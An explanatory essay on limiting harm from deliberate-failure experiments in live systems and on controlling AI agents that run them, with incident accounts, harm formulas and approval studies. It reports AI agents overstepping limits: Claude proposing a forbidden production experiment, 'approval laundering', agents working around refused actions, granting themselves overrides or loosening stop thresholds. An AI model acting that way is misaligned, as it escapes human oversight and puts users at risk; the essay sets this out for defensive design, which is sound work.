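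When the first site went offline, the engineers followed normal procedure and moved its traffic elsewhere. Alerts soon arrived from sites everywhere. The engineers switched off all of the team's automation, but in less than an hour the software had shut down and wiped many installations. Google's large installations were unharmed because it managed them differently, and they had enough capacity to take over the traffic. Users probably noticed only slower responses.

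Repairing the damage took much longer than causing it. The first installation was working again within three hours, and most of the capacity returned within three days, but the last machines were expected to take another month or two. The system for reinstalling machines could not handle thousands at once. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes what appears to be the same event slightly differently: an engineer was trying to send a single rack by hand, and the manual clean-up took two days. It also attributes the failure to a faulty query that selected every machine in the network.

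Google also had a near miss caused by outdated assumptions. A script that sent retired network switches for removal began to select every device that distributed incoming traffic, because the data it relied on had changed. The devices happened to keep working, even though Google's records now marked them for removal. In another case, Google engineers had set up a large storage system to leave the first disk in each machine unused. A year later, an automated program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data, and wiped the whole system. Google still had other live copies of the data.

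In all three incidents, the program had permission to take that type of action but acted on the wrong machines. A list of permitted actions would not have prevented any of them. A cap on the number of machines it could act on would have helped, as would a rule that an empty selection means no machines.

AWS's fault injection service follows that second rule. According to AWS, an experiment fails if the search finds no targets, and a blank label matches only resources whose label is blank. The service chooses all targets before the first fault and does not change them during the experiment. Customers can also limit an action to a number or percentage of the matching resources. The service rounds percentages down, so a request for 5% of four servers selects none, and the experiment does not run. But these limits only restrict the number of machines affected, so a customer who disables one server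 out of a hundred could still repeat Google's mistake with the database.

The software that enforces a limit can also be faulty. Facebook (2021) reported that an engineer's command, meant to assess the spare capacity of the network linking its data centres, instead disconnected all of them. Facebook's tool for checking such commands should have blocked this one, but failed to because of a bug. The command was meant only to take a measurement, so a rule limited to deliberate disruptions would not have covered it.

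### A rough formula for expected harm

A simple formula shows why reducing the size of an experiment helps less when its limits are unreliable:

expected harm ∝ p × [(1 − q) × f + q] × N × T

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". N is the number of users, f is the fraction of them that the plan exposes, and T is how long the harm lasts. The symbol p is the chance that the hypothesis is wrong, so that the fault hurts the people it reaches, and q is the chance that the failure escapes the limit and reaches everyone. A harmful fault hurts f × N people if the limit holds and all N if it fails.

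Suppose a service has a million users, the harm would last half an hour, and the hypothesis has a 10% chance of being wrong. If f and q are both 1%, the expression in square brackets is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0199, and the expected harm is about 995 user-hours. Halving the exposed group to 0.5% reduces this by only 25%, to about 748. Even an experiment that exposed almost nobody would have an expected harm of about 500 user-hours, because the failure would still have a 1% chance of reaching everyone.

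| Chance of escape (q) | Expected harm when f = 1% | Expected harm when f = 0.5% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 550 user-hours | 300 user-hours | 45% |
| 1% | 995 user-hours | 748 user-hours | 25% |
| 10% | 5,450 user-hours | 5,225 user-hours | 4% |

When f and q are equal, halving q helps as much as halving f. A team that already keeps its experiments small may therefore gain more by testing whether its limits work than by shrinking the groups further. Halving the duration or the chance of a wrong hypothesis would halve the expected harm in every row.

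The formula treats a failure as either fully contained or universal, though many failures spread only partway. It assumes that everyone is affected equally and for the same length of time, but an escaped failure often takes longer to fix. It also assumes that a correct hypothesis means no harm, which would be wrong if the fault injection software itself crashed. It cannot handle permanent losses, such as the deletion of someone's only copy of a file, because T would be infinite. The most uncertain number is q, since escapes are rare and tend to have different causes.

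The formula also treats f and T as independent, but with half as many users, a team may need to run an experiment for twice as long to collect the same evidence. If the harm also lasted twice as long, halving f from 1% to 0.5% would increase the expected harm by about 50%, because a failure that escaped would affect everyone for longer. A working automatic stop would usually prevent this. Still, an agent told only to minimise the number of people exposed could make its experiments more dangerous by prolonging them.

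### Limits in credentials and limits in instructions

A company can tell an AI agent not to do something, or withhold the credentials it would need to do it. Credentials are the keys and permissions a computer system checks before it carries out a command. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, q includes the chance that the agent misunderstands it, loses track of it during a long task or decides an exception is justified. Imoto's instructions to Claude prohibited experiments in production, but Claude suggested one anyway, and a separate script blocked it.

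Google made a similar change for its human engineers, who had needed full control of many machines to carry out routine tasks. For security reasons, Google replaced this access with programs that accept specific commands from authorised people and record who asked for what. Permission to install software no longer included permission to read the logs on the same machine. An agent could likewise have permission to ask an experiment platform to make calls to the bookmarks service fail for up to 1% of users, but not to change the servers directly. Some of the agents in later incidents had far more access than their tasks required.

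The cap has to cover every way of causing the same result. Kubernetes lets an application's owner cap how many of its running copies may be down at once because of deliberate actions, but the cap applies only when a tool requests removals through a channel that checks it first. A tool that deletes copies directly bypasses the cap, so an agent that can do both is limited only when it chooses to request removals. A company that wants the cap to hold should let the agent request removals but not delete copies directly.

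Credentials can also fail to prevent harm when the harmful action is authorised. Google's shutdown software was authorised to wipe machines, and Facebook's engineer was authorised to run maintenance commands. Permissions therefore need to limit how much can be done in a given period, for example to no more than five machines an hour. People also have to set the limits before they know every task the agent will face, so tight credentials will sometimes prevent a useful action. This drawback seems acceptable for actions that could affect many people, since the agent can still ask for more access.

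Some agents already make changes under limits first used for ordinary software releases. Neo4j's *The Autonomous Performance Agent* (2026), a conference listing, describes a Netflix agent that looks for wasted computing power in live services, proposes fixes and tests them through canary deployment, which applies a change to a small share of traffic first. A bad fix could cause the same kind of outage as a deliberate fault, so it makes sense to limit both in the same way, even though this agent doesn't run chaos experiments.

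### Shared caps for many agents

Experiments that each stay within a safe limit can still be unsafe together. If 20 agents each expose a separate 1% of users, together they expose 20%. If each agent chooses its 1% at random and independently, about 18% of users will be in at least one experiment, and some will be in several. Two faults that the system can tolerate on their own may cause an outage together, for instance when one disables a service and the other disables its fallback.

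Netflix's 5% regional cap limits the total traffic that experiments can affect, but the system that enforces it must count correctly when requests arrive together. Suppose experiments already affect 4% of a region's traffic, and two agents each ask to expose another 1%. If both check the total before either starts, both will find room under the cap, and the total will reach 6%. The system must reserve the first agent's share before it answers the second. Amados describes a related problem at Netflix, where several copies of the program that starts the catalogue tests may run at once while engineers update it. The engineers added safeguards so that only one copy starts a test for each new version of the data.

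In response to its own accidents, Google built a central service that other automated systems consult before they act. Perot and Schulman date it to 2009 and credit it with preventing many outages. A program submits the action it would take and the equipment it would affect, and the service returns a yes or no with a reason. The service approves a request only if every relevant rule allows the action, and it records each approval so that it can take it into account when evaluating the next request.

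One example rule allows at most 5% of the content delivery machines in a data centre to be restarting at once, and another allows programs to retire at most 1% of certain traffic-distributing devices per hour in each data centre. A third blocks changes that could affect Google's web search if its engineers have recently received an alert. The service can also stop approving a type of action when recent approvals have led to damage.

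The hourly limit matters because a program can do great harm in small steps. If a rule only limited each step to 1%, an agent could still take 100 steps in ten minutes. At 1% of the original number per hour, retiring every device would take 100 hours, or just over four days. The faulty script would still have selected the wrong devices, but people would have had days to notice instead of minutes. Limiting speed also protects against mistakes that nobody anticipated, provided someone is watching.

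This design also suits an agent that decides on its own to disrupt something, because the service evaluates the action itself. But the cap works only if the agent cannot act without approval. Perot and Schulman's slides sketch a way to enforce this with certificates, which a program would presumably have to present before the target system accepts its command.

Google's service can also be wrong, so its engineers test its rules, release changes to it gradually and keep an emergency button. They can also override a rule, for example to install an urgent security fix faster than usual, and each override expires automatically. An agent should not be able to grant itself an override. If it concludes that a large disruption would do good, it will also conclude that an override is justified, so the cap would fail in the cases where it matters most.

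## Who must agree and who must be told

Even with a cap on how much an action can disrupt, someone has to approve the action and decide whom to tell beforehand. Google, the workplace messaging company Slack and the European Union's financial regulators each have a process for this. In all three, people review a plan before anyone touches the live system. The processes differ mainly in whether the people who will have to deal with the failure are warned.

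### Google's company-wide drills

DiRT, Google's annual disaster drill, involves hundreds of engineering and operations staff over several days. A technical team with members from different parts of the company reviews every test, and every test needs a plan for undoing it. According to *Weathering the Unexpected*, this team also designs the major tests and causes the larger outages, so the riskiest tests may get less independent scrutiny than the small ones individual teams submit.

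A second team schedules the tests so that they don't conflict. Both teams staff a command centre that monitors every test in progress. If something unexpected happens, its experts reverse the test or repair the damage. Google exempts services that it already knows would fail a test, but it counts them as having failed so that a team cannot use an exemption to look reliable.

Other staff may get no warning before an outage. DiRT also deliberately excludes key experts and leaders to test whether everyone else can cope. In one drill, Google simulated a long power cut at a data centre, whose staff had to buy large amounts of diesel without the usual approvers at headquarters. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it. Instead, an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. With advance warning, someone would probably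 have looked up the procedure, and Google would not have discovered the problem.

DiRT still works this way. Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering*, a set of slides from March 2026, lists changing the settings of live services, starting services with known bugs and removing people who have important knowledge.

These drills can still be unsafe after review. Some have caused accidental outages, and Google's engineers had also reviewed the blocked-database test. The command centre is valuable because it lets people respond to problems the reviewers missed.

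### Slack's announced exercises

Slack began its exercises in January 2018 and announces them to its staff. As Slack's *Disasterpiece Theater* explains, one or two hosts write a plan and share it widely. The plan gives the exact commands they will run, how they will choose the servers, and which measurements and alerts to watch. The hosts also record how confident they are that production will behave like Slack's development environment, an internal test copy.

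Each plan contains a specific hypothesis. In Slack's example, the hypothesis is that shutting down a main database will slow dependent requests for 20 seconds and leave other requests unaffected. Fewer than 1,000 requests are expected to fail, and customers' apps are expected to retry all of them. Reviewers can judge whether customers would tolerate that much disruption, which they could not do if the plan only proposed to test how Slack copes without the database.

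At Slack, the relevant experts gather in one room or video call, and the hosts announce the exercise in a channel with more than 700 members. The group first causes the failure in the development environment and waits to see whether the system recovers by itself. It then decides whether to continue to production, and seriously considers stopping if automatic recovery failed or took too long, or if customers would notice more than a brief, minor slowdown. Slack does not count an exercise that ends before production as a failure, which makes it easier to stop.

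This trial run caught a mistake at Slack in 2019. Engineers wanted to cut off 25% of the company's Channel Servers, which broadcast new messages to users, to see whether spare servers would replace them. They had not fully accounted for an extra network layer that encrypts traffic between machines, so they isolated each server far more than planned. They stopped before the exercise reached production. A second attempt also ended early, because software that routes traffic around faults worked so well that no Channel Server failed. On the third attempt they cut off 25% of the servers, and replacements quickly took over.

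Anyone who approved the first attempt could have read the exact commands and still misjudged their effect, because a reviewer would have had to remember the encryption layer to see the error. In another exercise, however, the review was enough to reveal a weakness. The engineers planned to disconnect a cache server, which keeps copies of frequently used data, and later reconnect it. They realised that it would return with outdated copies because another server would have done its job in the meantime. They confirmed this in the development environment and then changed the program.

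### Attacks that EU law requires

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), in which testers simulate an attack on a firm's live systems by imitating real attackers' methods. Firms must do this at least every three years, unless the authority sets a different interval. The European Central Bank had already published a framework for such tests, TIBER-EU, in May 2018, according to an ECB (2025) guide.

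The technical standards are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). They cover systemically important banks, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and some other firms, unless the authority finds a test unjustified. The standards forbid testers from intentionally interrupting critical functions. But according to the standards, a test can still crash systems or destroy data, so the firm faces some of the same risks as in a chaos experiment.

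Article 27 sets requirements for the testers. According to FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, firms that test with their own staff must hire outside testers for every third test, and the most significant banks must always use outside testers.

The authority notifies the firm, which has six months to submit a document setting out the scope. The firm's management body and the authority must both approve this document. An outside company then studies the likely attackers and proposes scenarios. The leader of the firm's control team, a small group that manages the test, picks at least three of them. The testers write an attack plan, which the control team and the authority must both approve. The control team's leader and the authority's test managers must approve any later change to the timeline, scope or targets. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report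 on it at least weekly.

Only the control team, the management body, the testers, the outside company and the authority may know about the test, so the firm's defenders are not told. If the defenders detect the attack and start treating it as a real emergency, the control team contains their response where necessary. The leader of the control team may suspend the test if it threatens data or could disrupt the firm, its suppliers or the financial sector. As a last resort, and with the authority's agreement, the test may continue with the defenders taking part openly. Otherwise, the defenders learn of the test after the attack phase ends, and within ten weeks they and the testers replay what each side did.

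In both the EU's system and Google's, people who know about the test and can follow its effects have the power to stop it. An agent that runs experiments also needs someone in that position, because it may not detect that its plan has gone wrong.

### Surprise or notice

Surprise is useful when a test examines people. The European Commission reasons that security staff who know about a test will be more alert than usual, which would change the result. But warning engineers does not affect whether a spare server takes over. Slack says it is not yet trying to test its monitoring, so it loses little by announcing its exercises.

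The drawback of not telling people about a test is that those who believe the emergency is real will act on it. The EU standards require the control team to consider that the defenders themselves might interrupt critical activities or corrupt data. In Hawaii, an ordinary drill mistaken for a real emergency led to a false missile alert.

On 13 January 2018, the night supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced missile drill during the change to the day shift, choosing that time because it was difficult. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reports the first findings of the US Federal Communications Commission. The night supervisor had told the day supervisor about the drill, but the day supervisor thought it was for the night staff and was not in place to oversee it. The drill began with a recorded phone message that opened and closed with "exercise, exercise,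 exercise" but also included "this is not a drill". One officer reported hearing only "this is not a drill", and sent a live alert to the whole state.

The software displayed the same prompt for tests and real alerts, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and no second person had to agree. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same alert systems. The officer refused to speak to investigators, so Wiley could not judge whether the officer's belief was genuine. In its final report, the commission accepted that it was, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

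Afterwards, the agency decided that supervisors must receive advance notice of every drill and that two officers must validate every alert and test. A drill can still surprise the officers under these rules, which seems the right compromise, because the person who most needs to know about a drill is the one who could catch a dangerous response. The notice should also be in writing, since a few spoken words at a shift change were not enough in Hawaii. Secrecy has no comparable benefit when a test examines only machines.

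An AI agent that responds to outages can also mistake a planned fault for a real one, and it may restart or disconnect systems before a supervisor can step in. An agent that runs experiments should therefore record each one where staff and other agents can check it before they act. People, not the agent running the experiment, should decide whether to test the responding agent without warning. During such a test, they should block the responding agent's most dangerous actions.

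### Customers who were never asked

None of these procedures includes asking customers. Slack's announcements go to its staff. The firm's customers are not among the people who may know about an EU test, although the control team must assess possible harm to third parties.

One defence of these experiments is that customers accept some failure when they use a service with a published reliability target. Google argues that publishing targets tells users what to expect, but customers may never have seen the target, let alone agreed to it. A target is also an average, so an experiment that cuts off 1% of users for an hour hardly affects it, even though those users lose service for the whole hour.

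A service level agreement is closer to consent because it is a contract, and it often provides a refund if the company misses its target. Google has no such agreement with the public for its search engine. In its words, "we haven't signed a contract with the whole world". Some of the people at risk are not users, such as a worker waiting to be paid by an employer whose bank is running a test.

Customers have therefore not consented in any ordinary sense. A better defence than consent is that the harm is small and brief, that it may spare the same people a larger outage, and that asking everyone would be impractical. This defence is convincing for a viewer whose video restarts from the beginning, but much weaker for someone whose rent payment fails, because that person may lose more from the test than they could gain. Google's planned Chubby outages are easier to justify because they first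 affect other teams at Google.

When the possible harm is serious, a company can use volunteers or test accounts, as Uber does, or let business customers opt out. It can also notify and compensate the people it affected. In the EU's system, a public authority approves the scope and the plan. This gives customers some protection, but it is not the same as their consent. An agent should not treat a lack of complaints or an unspent error budget as permission from the people it would affect.

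### What an agent's approval must specify

If people approve a goal such as "test the payment service", the agent still makes most of the decisions. An approval for a disruptive action should specify at least:

- **Target:** the particular machines, services or accounts, and the largest number of people the action may affect. A description such as "idle servers" is too loose, because different servers may be idle by the time the agent acts.
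- **Action:** the exact commands and the effect they should have.
- **Duration:** how long the fault may last.
- **Expiry:** when the permission ends, whether or not the agent has used it.

The duration of a fault is easy to confuse with the expiry of the permission to cause it. Suppose a team lets an agent delay calls to a service for 30 minutes, and the permission expires at noon. If the agent starts at 11:55, the fault will last until 12:25, so the team must specify whether noon is the latest start or the latest finish. The permission should also end early if someone changes the target system in a way that affects the plan. The EU standards require testers to have "scope and date kill switches", which presumably shut down their tools outside the agreed systems or dates.

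Approvers need to understand what the exact commands will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative approval requests. A request to run a setup script can look routine even though the script could contain any code. The agent should show the expected effects next to the command, and ideally the results of a trial on a test copy. Slack's network test shows why a trial is useful even when the engineers wrote the commands themselves.

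The agent must also run the same action that was approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which an agent executes something different from what the user approved. The software that carries out the command should compare it with the approval and refuse to run it if they differ.

An approver may want to change a request rather than accept or refuse it, for instance by reducing the share of users affected from 1% to 0.1%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, supports this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that a refusal specify whether it rejects one action or a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent forbidden to shut down a database might cut off the database's network connection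 instead.

### Do people still read the requests?

Even a precise request gives little protection if nobody reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the requests are probably safe.

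Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, which checks commands with a separate classifier, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

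The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so requiring approval from both a tester and the check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Adding a second person would not have helped much either. Two people who each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25%, and each may read less carefully because the other is also checking. Hawaii's two-officer rule has the same weakness if both officers confirm the prompt without reading it.

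Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and people may be less careful in a vendor's test environment than with their own work. But independent research suggests a similar pattern. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true figures may be worse. In the study of mishandled files, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

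People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Many rejections are probably about preference rather than danger, but they suggest that people are reading the plans. This is a reason to ask someone to approve a whole experiment, as Slack does, and let software check each command against the approved plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production.

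*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Watching an agent may therefore replace some approvals for slow tasks, but it is a poor substitute when a fault can spread within seconds.

Companies can also try to keep approvers attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, auditing their decisions, and not letting anyone grant an approval they benefit from. A manager whose release is waiting for an experiment to finish should not be the experiment's only approver. A company could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally insert a fake dangerous request to learn whether its approvers would refuse a real one.

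### When standing approval is enough

Standing approval reduces the number of requests, but people who are tired of answering them may approve too much. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run at least some commands without asking. About 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so their rules were nearly as broad.

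More cautious rules have a different problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions a model had flagged. A third group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

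The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% in the group that decided every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, while the other group approved 40%. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that the system had already screened the requests, but the study cannot establish why. The groups were small, and Yan assigned some of the third group later instead of at random. Still, the result suggests that a standing rule protects people mainly when they use it to decide in advance.

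Standing approval is enough for a deliberate failure when the fault is a familiar type, the team can reverse it, and software enforces the limits on targets, users and time. Netflix's Monocle came close to this arrangement. The approval should expire so that someone has to decide whether to renew it. A new kind of fault, a larger group of users or an irreversible action needs fresh approval from a person who has read the plan.

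An agent should not turn a series of individual approvals into a standing approval on its own. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. The agent also should not extend a standing approval to a new purpose. For example, permission to restart a failing server does not allow it to stop a healthy one so that the team can learn from the outage.

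## Stopping an experiment and restoring the system

Stopping an experiment does not always undo the harm it has done. People who approve one usually assume that someone can end it if it goes wrong, but ending it may only involve letting calls to a service through again. Engineers may still have to restart overloaded servers, rebuild missing copies of data or recover messages that customers sent in the meantime. In Netflix's bookmarks experiment, stopping the fault is nearly enough, because a viewer's next request works as soon as the software stops labelling it. At GitHub, which hosts software code, engineers reversed a change within two minutes of an alert, but the outage lasted about half an hour. At Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, the cleanup after a successful test destroyed data.

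When an experiment harms customers, the harm lasts as long as it takes to notice it, stop the fault and recover. A stop condition mainly shortens the first two steps.

### Why Netflix needed fresher data

Netflix's usual monitoring data were about five minutes old, so an automatic stop that relied on them would have reacted at least that late. Suppose an experiment exposes 10,000 viewers and none of them can play a video. In five minutes they lose about 833 viewer-hours. If the data are ten seconds old, the unavoidable loss falls to about 28 viewer-hours.

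Basiri and colleagues explain that the feed Netflix added, which updates every second, runs as a separate counting job for each experiment. It counts video starts and downloads but not everything a viewer might care about, so a fault that broke only the search page could continue until someone noticed it in the slower data.

Netflix still uses the slower, fuller data to analyse the result after the experiment, while the automatic stop applies a cruder test. This is reasonable because an experiment stopped by mistake can be run again, whereas a wrong conclusion could leave a weakness in place.

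### How often chance stops a harmless experiment

Netflix had to raise its error threshold because fresh data come in small amounts, and small counts vary a lot by chance.

Suppose the experimental group normally produces two errors a minute on average, and the software stops the experiment if it counts eight or more in any minute. If the errors are independent, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare events in a fixed period. With an average of λ, the chance of exactly k errors is

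P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). When λ is 2, the chances of zero to seven errors add up to 99.89%, which leaves 0.11% for eight or more. A healthy system would therefore cross the threshold in about one minute in 900. Over the 60 minutes of an hour-long run, the chance of crossing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0011)^60, or about 6%. A team that ran 100 harmless experiments of this length would stop about six of them by chance. If the software checked the latest 60 seconds every second, instead of once a minute, it would stop more.

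A higher threshold causes fewer false stops but takes longer to detect real harm. The table compares three rules, assuming that a harmful fault raises errors from two to six a minute.

| Rule for stopping | Harmless hour-long runs stopped by chance | Average time to stop the harmful fault |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more errors in one minute | 6% | 4 minutes |
| 10 or more errors in one minute | 0.3% | 12 minutes |
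| 6 or more errors in two of the last three minutes | 3% | 4 minutes |

Raising the threshold from eight to ten nearly eliminates false stops, but a moderately harmful fault then lasts three times as long. Waiting for a second bad minute halves the false stops with almost no drawback in this example, but it is slower to stop a severe fault. If errors jump to 30 a minute, either single-minute rule will almost certainly stop the experiment after one minute, while the two-minute rule needs two. A team could use both kinds of rule, with a high limit for any one minute and a lower one for repeated bad minutes.

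These calculations assume that errors are independent, but one faulty device can break that assumption. Suppose a television in the experimental group retries every ten seconds and fails each time. It adds six errors a minute, so the other viewers need only two more to reach eight. That happens in about 59% of minutes, so the experiment will almost certainly stop within five minutes. The two-minute rule makes this worse, because the television reaches six errors every minute by itself. Counting the devices that had errors would help more than changing the threshold, because the television would then count once however often it retried.

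An AI agent that designs experiments will sometimes stop one unnecessarily, and the easiest way for it to complete more experiments is to loosen the stopping threshold. A person should therefore approve the threshold and any later change to it. Before approving, that person could run the stopping rule on a week of ordinary data to see how often it would have stopped an experiment that had no effect.

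### Stop conditions in Amazon's service

Customers of AWS's fault injection service set their own thresholds for stopping an experiment. They create an alarm in CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, for a measurement such as response time, and name the alarm in the experiment's plan. If the alarm goes off, the service stops the experiment, and nobody can resume it. AWS also lets customers enter "none" as the stop condition. Some sample plans in its documentation do this, so an agent that copied one would produce a plan with no alarm to stop the experiment.

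An alarm can be set to go off only after several bad measurements, such as four bad minutes out of five on AWS. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* suggests two out of three as a good default for most live systems. An alarm that needs three bad minutes in a row takes at least three minutes to go off, plus any reporting delay. Customers can pay more for alarms that check periods as short as ten seconds.

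The alarm also needs a rule for what to do when measurements stop arriving. For DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases, AWS alarms ignore missing data and stay in their current state unless the customer changes this setting. If an experiment cut off the measurements while everything looked healthy, such an alarm would keep reporting that. In a chaos experiment, missing data should normally stop the run, because nobody can tell whether it is doing harm.

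For some faults, the service can also restore the target. For example, a customer might ask it to shut down servers and start them again after two minutes. According to AWS's *Stop an experiment*, if someone stops the experiment early, the service completes any unfinished restoration before the experiment ends. But some actions have no restoration step. AWS's example is terminating a server, which deletes it. The service can keep checking the stop condition for a set time afterwards, but stopping the experiment then only prevents later steps and does not bring the server back.

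Before the service runs a fault inside a server, it writes a script there that can remove the fault. AWS (2026) describes this as a way to restore the server even if the action fails or ends unexpectedly. This order is sensible because a fault that slows the server's network connection could also make it harder to send new instructions. Even after a stop, faults in Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, may continue for up to 20 seconds because the affected programs only check for new instructions at intervals.

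In September 2024, AWS added a "safety lever" that stops every experiment in a customer's account in one region and prevents new ones from starting. A company might use it during a big sale or in response to an alarm. The lever is off by default. Some experiments may still be running while it takes effect.

An agent should be able to turn the lever on but not off. AWS uses the same command for both, so a company would need an additional check to enforce this. The agent also should not be able to get around a stop by starting a new experiment from the same plan, which the service permits once the lever is off. Netflix's Monocle will not repeat a failed experiment until a person has looked at the result, and that rule would be suitable here. The lever covers only experiments that run through the fault injection service, so it will not stop an agent that shuts down servers with ordinary commands.

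### When the emergency tool needs the broken system

Slack engineers often use an internal tool called Confabulator to change the settings of live services during an outage. In one particularly bad outage the tool did not work, and they had to make and deploy the change by hand. Afterwards, Slack recreated the conditions in an exercise. The engineers cut Confabulator off from the Slack service, left the rest of the tool intact, and tried to make a change that would have no effect, but the tool failed again.

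The tool normally used Slack to validate a proposed change. Validation would be impossible if Slack was down, so the developers had added an emergency mode that skipped it. But both modes also tried to post a notice in a Slack channel before making the change. Posting the notice had no time limit of its own, so when Slack was down, the tool waited until the whole operation timed out and never made the change. Slack has since improved the tool and checked the time limits in similar systems.

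The notice was useful in ordinary work, and it was reasonable to want a record of every emergency change, but the repair should not have had to wait for the notice. The tool could have made the change first and posted the notice later, or saved the notice somewhere else.

An unplanned outage at the monitoring company Datadog involved a similar problem on a larger scale. A system update disconnected many of its servers in one European region from the network. According to Datadog's *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023), the engineers took some time to realise that they could fix the servers by restarting them. The outage had also removed their monitoring and their access to Kubernetes, which managed the servers. Datadog ran Kubernetes's own control programs on its clusters, so the tools for repairing the system depended on parts of it.

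AI agents can add more dependencies of this kind. To stop a fault, an agent may need a working network, a login service, a tool for issuing commands and a connection to the company that runs its model. If an experiment breaks any of these, the agent may be unable to stop it. Before the experiment, someone should list everything the stop command needs and check that the fault cannot disable any of it. It is safer still to have a program on the affected machine end the fault after a set time, because then no stop command has to reach the machine.

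### GitHub stopped in two minutes and recovered in thirty

GitHub had built a second facility to connect its systems to the internet so that it would no longer depend on a single site. The new facility had carried live traffic alongside the old one since January 2023. On 29 June, engineers tested whether it could take over if the main facility failed. According to GitHub (2023), an error in its network settings kept the new site from working as the main facility. GitHub went down in parts of North and South America, particularly on the US East Coast.

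Monitoring alerted the engineers immediately, and within two minutes they had reversed the change and brought the main facility back online. The outage still lasted about 32 minutes because the system needed time to redistribute traffic, and the routers at the edge of GitHub's network had to recalculate their paths before the public could connect. GitHub's *Incident On 2023-06-29* (2023), posted the same day, shows that the company's first public notice came 13 minutes after the outage began. By then the engineers had probably stopped the fault.

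A faster stop condition would have helped very little here, because having software reverse the change the moment the alert arrived would have directly saved at most two minutes. It might have saved more if the routers had not yet adjusted to the change, but the published accounts contain no evidence on this. An approval for this kind of test should therefore state how long recovery will take as well as how quickly someone can reverse the change. If GitHub's engineers had planned on a two-minute outage, they would have underestimated the harm by a factor of about 16.

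The new site's five months of successful operation turned out to be weak evidence that it could work without the old main site, because the main site had been doing whatever the new one could not. An agent that relied on that record would probably have judged the test safe, as people did.

### Honeycomb's 2024 test had no way back

Honeycomb rents servers from Amazon in three availability zones, which are roughly equivalent to separate data centres. In 2024, it deliberately destroyed a third of its live infrastructure to see whether the rest would keep working if one zone failed.

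Honeycomb's *Deploy on Friday?* describes a test that engineers first wanted to be able to cancel partway through. They planned to disconnect each server from the network but keep it running, so that they could reconnect it if necessary. They dropped this plan because Kubernetes did not easily accept servers back after a long absence, and changing that would have been so complicated that it seemed likely to add more risk than it removed. They decided to destroy the servers instead and rely on preparation.

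Honeycomb's engineers ran more than a dozen tests outside production. In the first, the program that sends alerts to customers stopped working because it spent its 30-second time limit trying to reach a server that the test had destroyed, and never tried the other two servers. Another problem would have made up to a third of traffic fail throughout the test for customers who reach Honeycomb through a private connection inside Amazon's network. The engineers found a workaround and used it during the real test.

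In production, the servers that receive customers' data normally use 80–90% of their assigned processing power, compared with 20–30% in one of the test copies. The engineers could not learn everything from the copies, so they also practised on those servers in production. They shut down a few at a time, watched the effect, and slowly worked up to a third of them. Honeycomb keeps at least three copies of its customers' data, so destroying one zone would not destroy the only copy of any of it.

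Honeycomb announced the test on its public status page as planned maintenance and ran it on a Friday just after the daily peak, when its engineers were at work. After its outage, GitHub instead promised to schedule tests for times when they would affect as few customers as possible. The two policies suit different risks. GitHub's engineers spent most of the outage waiting for the network to recover, so it would have done less harm at a quieter hour. Honeycomb had to prepare for problems nobody had seen before, which tired engineers would have handled less well.

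Honeycomb's *Destroy on Friday* reports about 31 seconds of errors during the test, affecting roughly 1% of requests. Some customers' searches were briefly slow, as in the earlier tests, and others failed, which had not happened before. After about 15 minutes, the engineers were confident that the system could run on two zones indefinitely and ended the test. Most services were back to normal within an hour or two, but Kafka, the software that stores incoming data, took 11 hours to rebuild all its copies. Until then, a second failure would have been more dangerous than usual, even though customers had seen no errors since the test.

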